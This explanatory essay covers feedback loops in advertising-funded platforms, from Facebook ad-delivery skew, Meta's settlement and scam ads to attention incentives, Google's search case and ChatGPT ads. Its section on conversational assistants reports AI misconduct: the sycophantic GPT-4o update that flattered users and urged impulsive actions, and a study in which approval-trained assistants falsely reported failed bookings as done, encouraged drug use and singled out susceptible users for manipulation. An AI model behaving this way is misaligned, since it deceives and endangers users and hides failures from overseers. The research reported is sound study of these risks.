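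The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each and linking to real job listings. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people it reaches, so they built audiences from North Carolina voter records so that a person's location indicated their race. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white. Ads for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. The audience for supermarket jobs was as much as 85% female.

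The audiences for housing ads also varied by race. An estimated 27% of the people who saw the luxury rental ads were white, compared with 49% for the ads for cheap houses for sale. The ads for cheap houses were the unusual ones, since a generic ad unrelated to housing reached about the same racial mix as the luxury rental ads.

Budget alone also changed the gender mix of an ad's audience. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% male with a very low daily budget and under 45% male with a high one. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an ad with a low budget loses more of those auctions.

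The researchers also found that the skew begins before anyone responds to an ad. They made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US adults, the "male" squares reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for the "female" ones. People couldn't see the difference between the squares, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

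Somebody who never sees ads for lumber jobs can't click on one, so the system gets no feedback from them that could correct its prediction. Ali and colleagues note that such a person also has no way to find or change the inference. The researchers' campaigns lasted a day or less, so they didn't test whether retraining makes the skew worse over time. They also caution that other companies' lumber ads might reach a different audience.

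### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads, and they settled immediately. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It also dropped a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

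The result was the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that it compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all recent ad views among the eligible audience, and $d_g$ is its share of views of this ad, the variance is

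$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

If men account for 50% of the eligible views but 40% of the actual ones, the variance is 10%. VRS then raises or lowers the ad's bids for different users to close the gap. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance at or below 10% for 81% of ads when measured by estimated race, and for 91.7% when measured by gender.

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as housing to switch VRS on. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without VRS and was below 10% in all 18 with it. But the ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. For a hair-product ad that Facebook otherwise showed mostly to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of it in four of six tests, so fairer shares can come partly from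 showing an ad to fewer people.

The researchers didn't have Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the VRS ads as their baseline. This may make the VRS ads look closer to the target than they were. However, very different ads reached similar audiences in the tests once VRS was on, which is good evidence that VRS counteracts the effect of content.

The protection seems weaker where the settlement doesn't require it. Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, compared with 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad and 60–65% without VRS.

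The settlement's targets also count views instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would be rated perfectly balanced. Small and large campaigns have equal weight, so Meta could meet the targets while exempting its largest campaigns, although Imana and colleagues found no evidence that it does. An alternative they tried, which splits the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost.

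Official checks have been narrower. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five compliance reports by the consulting firm Guidehouse up to late 2024. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, received no data on costs and ran no test ads. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026 under the terms in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023).

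### Scam advertising

An ad that promises impossible returns may attract many clicks, which make it cheaper to run. Bottou and colleagues noted that deceptive ads could do well in an auction this way. In November 2025 Reuters reported on the problem at Meta, drawing on internal documents. The articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation treats the click as a sign of interest. The system therefore sends more scam ads to people who have just shown that they might fall for one. Reuters' description of the documents doesn't include the size of the increase. The effect could be worse when a fraudster optimises for conversions, because the ads would then target the people most likely to hand over money, but the articles don't report evidence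 of this.

The harm can be much greater than a wasted click. American prosecutors described a case in which people who clicked on ads on Facebook and Instagram joined WhatsApp groups run by fake investment advisers, who persuaded them to buy stock at inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged likely scammers below that threshold more for ads, through what it called "penalty bids".

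A penalty of this kind can keep a suspected scam from winning the auction or, if it is too small to do that, raise the price the scam pays. Suppose a suspected scam scores $40 per thousand views, with a $1 bid and a 4% predicted click rate, and an honest ad scores $30. Without a penalty, the scam wins and pays $0.75 per click. If the platform cuts the scam's score by 30%, to $28, the honest ad wins. If it cuts the score by only 20%, to $32, the scam still wins but pays $0.94 per click, so the platform earns more from it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the launch showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests that the penalties kept some scams out.

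Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a new figure. In a statement reported in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company put fraud at less than 10% of revenue. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, which is encouraging, although people can report only the scams they recognise.

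The documents also say that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Meta made over $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. In the second half of that year, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of that revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. After the November report, two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

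## Whether advertising revenue makes platforms maximise attention

Critics argue that advertising gives companies a reason to rank content for attention. A company's ad revenue is the number of ads people see multiplied by the average price per ad. An auction picks the ads, but the ranking of ordinary posts and videos affects how long people stay, and people who stay longer see more ads. Managers therefore judge their teams by measures that track revenue, such as time spent or return visits, and engineers train the ranking model on behaviour that predicts those measures.

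### Time, ad load and price

For a feed or a video site, the revenue from one person is roughly

$$R = T \times a \times p,$$

where $T$ is the time they spend, $a$ is the number of ads per minute and $p$ is the price of showing one ad. The invented video site runs one ad for every five minutes of viewing. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand ads, someone who watches for an hour a day sees 12 ads and brings in 12 cents. The site could earn 10% more by keeping that viewer for six extra minutes, but also by running 10% more ads or charging 10% more for each. Longer viewing does bring in more money, then, but it isn't the only way to do so.

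The value of a minute also varies from person to person. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recorded what 1,810 American Facebook users saw on their computers. The average ad load (the share of the feed made up of ads) was 12.8% on Facebook, 11.4% on X and 8.7% on Reddit. About 70% of the variation in ad load came from lasting differences between people. Facebook users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads had loads nearly 2 percentage points lower than the rest. People who spend more of their time in comment sections also see fewer ads for the amount they read, so an hour in the comments may earn the platform less than an hour of scrolling.

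Time spent matters even less in search. A search engine earns money when someone clicks an ad, and a person who finds a plumber in ten seconds may bring in more revenue than one who browses all evening. The argument therefore applies mainly to feeds and video.

### Goals for time spent

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have made public some of the goals companies set for their teams. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, quotes an unsealed message in which Zuckerberg asked that "teen time spent be our top goal of 2017". The group's list of court exhibits, *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), includes Meta slides from 2018 that put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. Advertising brings in over 97% of Meta's revenue, so presumably nearly all of the $270 would come from ads. The list also includes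 YouTube slides from 2021 on which someone asked how the company measured wellbeing and answered, "we're not?"

A campaign group picks the most damaging lines, and the companies dispute what they mean. Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals to increase the time people spent there. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed documents that seemed to contradict this. Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have such goals but had deliberately moved to a focus on usefulness, assuming that people use valuable things more (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). Google told Politico that the lawsuits "fundamentally misunderstand" YouTube (*Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs*).

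Lanier also showed later "milestones" that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Zuckerberg disputed Lanier's reading of them. A projection differs from a target, but a team may treat it as one if managers compare the team's results with it. The documents are good evidence that Meta set goals for time spent on its platforms in the 2010s and weaker evidence about what it does now.

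The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered $1 billion in penalties (IAPP, *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*).

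Later that month, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended a trial in Oakland before the jury decided the states' claims. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed that isn't personalised, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). An independent auditor will check how Meta carries out the changes.

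These cases concerned harm to young people and what the companies told the public, so they didn't settle whether advertising was the reason for the design. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, linked the two in his testimony in Oakland, saying the company makes no money from people who step away from the product. Mosseri, who runs Instagram, had testified in Los Angeles that profiting at the expense of people's wellbeing is bad for the company in the long run.

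One term of the settlement suggests that Meta worries about losing attention to its competitors. The states will receive 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay the same amount between them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

There is less doubt that companies train rankings on user behaviour, since YouTube has used watch time and Facebook has used a points system for interactions. But this doesn't show that advertising is the cause, because Netflix, which earns most of its money from subscriptions, also trains its homepage model on how strongly viewers respond.

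### What hiding toxic posts does to ad views

If advertising rewards attention, a platform could lose money by removing unpleasant content that people can't help looking at. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. A machine-learning model estimated the share of human raters who would call each item toxic, and the extension hid every item with an estimate above 0.3. This removed 7% of the text items and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

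People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 2.3 fewer ads a day there, a 27% drop. On Twitter, ad views fell by 6%. At the price the researchers used, $6.72 per thousand views, Facebook lost about 65 cents per person over the six weeks. That loss is small per person but would matter to a company with billions of users.

Treated users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose some attention to competitors that don't. However, the posts and comments treated users wrote became 25–30% less toxic, which benefits people who had no part in the decision.

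A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain the result. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. Suggestive evidence also showed that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, while profanity made no clear difference to the amount. Some toxic posts probably attract attention without benefiting the reader, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user.

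This is fairly good evidence that toxic posts hold attention, but it doesn't show that a platform must lose revenue by demoting them. The extension could only hide posts, whereas a platform can replace them with something better. YouTube's watch time rose after it demoted tabloid-style videos, and activity on Facebook didn't fall when its ranking stopped counting the angry reaction. The 65-cent figure also holds only if ad prices stay the same, and advertisers might pay more to appear beside civil posts. The participants were heavy desktop users who had mostly joined the study through ads on Twitter, so the effect on typical phone users could differ.

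### How a long test of ad load differs from a short one

Google's search team found that showing as many ads as possible appears to maximise revenue in short tests but not in long ones, because people who have seen too many poor ads stop looking at ads. The team calls this ads blindness. People can also learn to look at ads more, which the team calls ads sightedness.

Suppose a search page shows four ads, and users click each one on 2% of searches. That makes 8 clicks per 100 searches. Google adds a fifth ad, and over the following months users become up to 30% less willing to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that such changes follow an exponential curve reasonably well. If the curve here is

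$$\text{fall in click rate after } t \text{ days} = 30\% \times (1 - e^{-t/30}),$$

the results are:

| Time since the change | Clicks per ad | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Before (four ads) | 2.00% | 8.0 |
| First day (five ads) | 2.00% | 10.0 |
| 7 days | 1.88% | 9.4 |
| 33 days | 1.60% | 8.0 |
| 90 days | 1.43% | 7.1 |

In an example with invented numbers, a one-week test would show a gain of about 17%, but after three months the site would have lost 11% of its clicks.

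Running the test for longer isn't enough, because over three months, seasons and software changes also alter the difference between a four-ad page and a five-ad page, and those shifts can be bigger than the learning effect. Hohnhold and colleagues solve this by adding a final period in which both groups get the same page, with four ads in this example. People who had five ads for three months then click 5.7 times per 100 searches, compared with 8 for the other group. Since the pages are now identical, the gap must come from what people learned earlier.

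The drawback is that the team gets the result only after the test ends. To track the learning during the test, the team also gives the five-ad page to a new random sample of users each day. On day 90, that day's sample clicks 10 times per 100 searches, while users who have had the page from the start click 7.1 times.

Google found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked drove their later willingness to click. It changed its auction in 2011 to take account of this, and over two years it cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50%. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes the long-run business effect of fewer ads as neutral or even positive. This is a company's account of its own success, but the experimental method is sound, and Google's willingness to risk revenue by halving the ad load suggests that the team believed its results.

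Music streaming shows a similar gap between short and long tests. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied the number of audio ads on the music service Pandora for 21 months. Listening hours fell linearly as ads increased, and some listeners switched to paid subscriptions. The full effect was three times what a month-long test would have found.

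More ads don't always make a service worse. In another experiment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise, Sahni and Zhang (2024) studied a search engine that showed some users 17% fewer ads. The users who saw more ads were more satisfied. Someone searching for a new sofa may want to see what shops are offering, whereas an audio ad interrupts the music.

These results are evidence against the claim that companies always gain by showing more ads, but not against the claim that advertising revenue makes platforms maximise attention. A company that shows fewer ads per page to keep people coming back is still protecting its future ad views.

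### Facebook with and without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users almost free of ads, without telling them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries in 2022, about a quarter of them from this group. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum that ranged from $5 to $100 in the United States. A few participants, chosen at random, actually received the offer, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

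The median person without ads wanted $31.95, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The 95% interval for the difference runs from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. Ads may therefore have no effect on what Facebook is worth to people, and any loss is probably below about 10% of its value. People with ads spent 9.4% less time there, so if Facebook had judged its value by time alone, it would have concluded that ads made it noticeably worse.

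Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta when the paper came out, and a fifth had done so during the research. The result is still fairly convincing because the sample was large and the payments were real. A more important limit is that both groups saw posts from the same ranking, which an ad-funded company had built and tuned mostly on people who see ads. If advertising had made that ranking worse, it would have done so for both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. The study measures how much the ads themselves bother people, but the argument about attention concerns the rest of what the platform shows them.

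In a 2026 Facebook experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to cut the ads some people saw by 82%. Time on Facebook rose by about 6% over six weeks, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, and the effect stayed small over 19 weeks. Dividing the change in time by the change in ad load gives an elasticity of −0.07. At that elasticity, a 10% rise in ad load would reduce time on Facebook by about 0.7%, so people would see about 9% more ads in total.

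At a fixed price per ad, raising the ad load would increase revenue until the elasticity fell to −1, and Facebook appears to be far from that point. User impatience is therefore probably not what keeps it from showing more ads. A more likely reason is that extra slots would lower the price of each ad, though effects that take longer than 19 weeks to appear could also matter.

The experiment also replaced some people's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for others. These people clicked on far fewer ads, and over 19 weeks their time on Facebook fell by 13%. Badly matched ads seem to drive people away more than the number of ads does. This gives Facebook another reason to collect data for targeting, besides the higher prices that advertisers pay for targeted ads.

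### Whether subscriptions remove the pull

A subscriber pays the same for watching one hour or forty. An extra hour adds revenue only if it makes them more likely to renew, and it may cost the company money for bandwidth or royalties. An ad-funded site earns something from every extra hour, even from a viewer who was never going to leave.

In the first version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making content more compulsive lengthens sessions but reduces the user's benefit from 5 to almost zero. An ad-funded company that earns the same from every item would make the content as compulsive as it could without causing the user to quit. A company that charged for each session could ask up to 5 for the original content but almost nothing for the most compulsive version, so it would earn most by leaving the content unchanged.

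That result assumes that people know what they gain from a service and stop paying when it isn't worth the price. But some forget to cancel, and others may judge a subscription's value by how much they used it. The company also has to predict who will renew, and recent use is an easy predictor to use. Renewals, like the return visits that Pinterest wanted to increase, are hard to train on directly, so a subscription service may well train its ranking on viewing time too. I expect subscriptions to weaken the pressure to maximise attention, particularly for loyal users, but not to remove it.

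Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate a Facebook funded by subscriptions. Profits were similar to those under advertising, but users were worse off, because people react much more strongly to a price than to ads. When the simulated users could choose, about 17% paid to avoid ads. But the simulation holds content quality constant, so it doesn't show whether a company funded by subscriptions would rank posts differently. A company that offers both versions may also have mixed motives, because the Pandora result implies that annoying ads can sell subscriptions.

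Advertising and retention are only two of the objectives a platform may have for its ranking. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare an ideal of independent advice with fifteen other objectives. They class generating advertising inventory as a way to capture value immediately, and engagement and retention as ways to create future value. Other objectives include selling the platform's own products, learning users' preferences, making people dependent on a group of linked services, spreading an ideology and keeping the platform safe.

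Franck and Peitz also note that outsiders can see a platform's design more easily than they can infer its purpose. Autoplay, for example, could serve advertising, retention or the convenience of someone cooking dinner. To isolate the effect of advertising, researchers would need to compare rankings on services that earn money differently but are otherwise alike. None of the experiments described here does that. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that advertising gives feed and video companies a reason to seek attention, although competition and the need to retain users would provide part of that reason even without advertising.

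### The search loop in *United States v. Google*

Advertising revenue can reinforce a feedback loop across the whole search market. People's searches and clicks show which results are useful. A search engine uses these data to improve its results, which attracts more users and advertisers. Its owner can then spend some of the revenue to make it the default in browsers and on phones, which brings in more searches and more data.

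This loop was central to the US government's antitrust case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with it. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. Thirteen months of its user data were equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion, mostly to companies such as Apple, under agreements that made it the default search engine.

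Google argued that people use its search engine because it is better, and that extra data bring diminishing returns. Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine, but found that its default agreements denied rivals the scale they needed to compete. The ruling also describes a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. So although pleasing users may raise revenue in the long run, as the ads-blindness research suggests, a platform loses little revenue by failing to please them if they have few alternatives or rarely change a default.

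In September 2025, Judge Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google may still pay for default placement, but not for exclusivity, and a later order limited default agreements to one year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results. Sharing this data weakens the advantage Google gets from having more users, but the payments can still bring in users. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to delay the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington in February.

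## How the loop works in conversational assistants

Feeds and search engines mostly choose among things that other people have made, while a conversational assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its own replies. These replies can affect later versions of the assistant. Users rate them, and OpenAI trains on the ratings. Users also publish replies online, where developers gather text for new models. Since February 2026, some users have seen ads below the replies, so OpenAI earns money from their conversations and learns which ads they click.

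### Training on approval

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers then train it on people's judgements. Typically, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the developers fit a second model, called a reward model, that gives each reply a score, $r$. They choose the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

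$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Next, they train the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the assistant gave reply $y$ before this training, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. Before this training, the assistant praises the plan half the time and points out the flaw half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the praise, the praise scores about 0.41 higher. With $\tau = 1$, the trained assistant praises the plan 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\tau = 0.1$, it praises the plan 98% of the time and points out the flaw only 2% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred to hear about the flaw.

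Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five leading assistants. They also analysed a public set of human comparisons of replies and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views.

Flattery can also bring people back to an assistant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an assistant. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the assistant again. If a company trained an assistant on ratings and checked the result against return visits,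 both measures would therefore favour flattery, and the check would not reveal the problem.

ChatGPT collects this kind of feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

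### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, different handling of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

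Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs ratings have 20% of the total weight, the candid reply is ahead by 0.4 points. If they have 50%, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.5. As in a social feed, changing the weights can change which reply scores higher, even if what users like stays the same.

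OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation results and user data. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

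Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testers, and hold back a model because of its behaviour even if it scored well.

OpenAI did not publish results that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode is fairly weak evidence that the ratings were the main cause. It is much better evidence that a live comparison that measures approval can't detect when a model has become too good at winning approval.

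### Finding the most susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained fairly small open models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, directly on users' approval. Another language model simulated the users and rated the replies. The conversations covered therapy-style chats, help with bookings, advice about harmful actions, and political questions. After each round, they trained the assistant to imitate highly rated conversations and avoid badly rated ones.

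The assistants reliably learned harmful ways to please users. The assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking software had failed, and users gave it good ratings because they believed it. In one therapy-style chat, the assistant encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

In another test, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The assistant learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. To see why training would favour this, suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 3, while susceptible users rate honest advice 4 and harmful encouragement 10. The assistant would then get the highest ratings by giving honest advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to susceptible ones.

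| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 3.14 |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible 2% | 8.04 |

Targeting gets the highest average, but only by 0.12 points, so a company watching the average would barely notice.

The researchers tried two remedies: adding ordinary safety training, and using a language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem.

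The recommenders in the earlier simulations of user tampering earned more reward by changing people over many steps. In this experiment, some users were susceptible from the start, so an assistant could earn more just by finding them, and training only on the immediate rating offers little protection against that. But the researchers built the susceptibility into their simulated users and put clues to it in the conversations. Real people may give fewer clues, and may not rate the reply at all. OpenAI's thumbs signal was also only one of several rewards. The experiment shows that training on approval can lead an assistant to find vulnerable users, but not how often this happens with commercial assistants.

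### When models train on generated text

An assistant's replies also end up in essays, product reviews and web pages, and developers collect many of these to train later models. This could amplify a bias in the replies even if no users rate them.

Suppose 70% of human-written sentences about a nurse use "she". A model that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time. If half of the next training set comes from that model and the other half from people, the share of "she" rises to 85%. A model that picks words in proportion to their frequency will write "she" 70% of the time, so adding its output leaves the share at 70%.

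*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) analysed this effect in general and tested it on image classification, text generation, and the task of describing who does what in a picture. It found that bias was more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. Training on ratings tends to reduce this resemblance, since it can turn a 60% preference into something the assistant does 98% of the time. The ratings loop may therefore make the text loop worse.

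Repeated training on generated text can also make rare things disappear. If a phrase appears in 1% of documents and a model generates 100 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The successor then has no examples of it to learn from, and neither do later models.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. Models lose rare content first, and eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval architecture to continue, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails. The decline was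 minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

Many news reports treated collapse as the likely fate of models trained on the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the main experiments threw away old data in each round, whereas developers usually add new data to what they already have. They worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship. If $E$ is the error after the first round, the error after $n$ rounds is

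$$nE \ \text{ with replacement}, \qquad \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)E \ \text{ with accumulation}.$$

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if the data are replaced each round and 1.55 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.65 times the original. Experiments with language models, molecular structures and images showed the same broad pattern.

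Hardt's result that retraining seeks out the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model suggests why human text helps so much. Suppose generated text makes up a share $\beta$ of each training set, and every round of training adds a new error $e$ to whatever the model has inherited. The model's distance from human text, $g$, then follows

$$g_{t+1} = \beta g_t + e,$$

and settles at $e/(1-\beta)$. With half the data generated, the lasting error is $2e$. With 90% generated, it is $10e$. Only when all the data are generated does the error grow without limit. Human text keeps pulling the model back, but more weakly as its share falls.

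This makes sudden collapse unlikely for a developer who keeps a good archive of human writing, but quality could still suffer. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The disagreement is partly over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight definitions from the literature. Some count a model as collapsed when its error stops falling, while others require the error to grow without limit.

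People mostly publish the assistant replies they like, so the replies that reach the web aren't a random sample either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated training on such selections moves a model towards what people prefer, even without a reward model. If no fresh human data are added, the model's outputs also become less varied. This selection probably helps with code, which people can test before they share it, but it could again favour flattery in advice about a quarrel with a friend.

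### How ChatGPT sells and places ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 for logged-in adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads. That October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

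The ads are labelled and appear below replies. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, so the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, have the system optimise for conversions, and supply hints about the conversations in which their product might be relevant. The suggested maximum bid is $3 to $5 per click.

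Selecting an ad takes several steps, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026):

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters apply policy rules and manage advertisers' budgets.
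4. An auction tool sets the placement and price, and a last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

The auction has the same sort of feedback loop as those in search and social media, since the ads that OpenAI shows determine which clicks and sales it can learn from. OpenAI started by selling views and added bidding per click in May. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns were bidding for clicks or other outcomes by the end of August, and that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. But someone who asks ChatGPT to compare mattresses may be about to buy one anyway, so conversions are an especially doubtful measure of these ads' effect.

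### Which signals choose an ad

Published accounts differ on whether past conversations affect which ads ChatGPT shows. When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads as factors in choosing ads. But Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a system that uses only the current topic, general location and device type until the user opts in to personalised ads.

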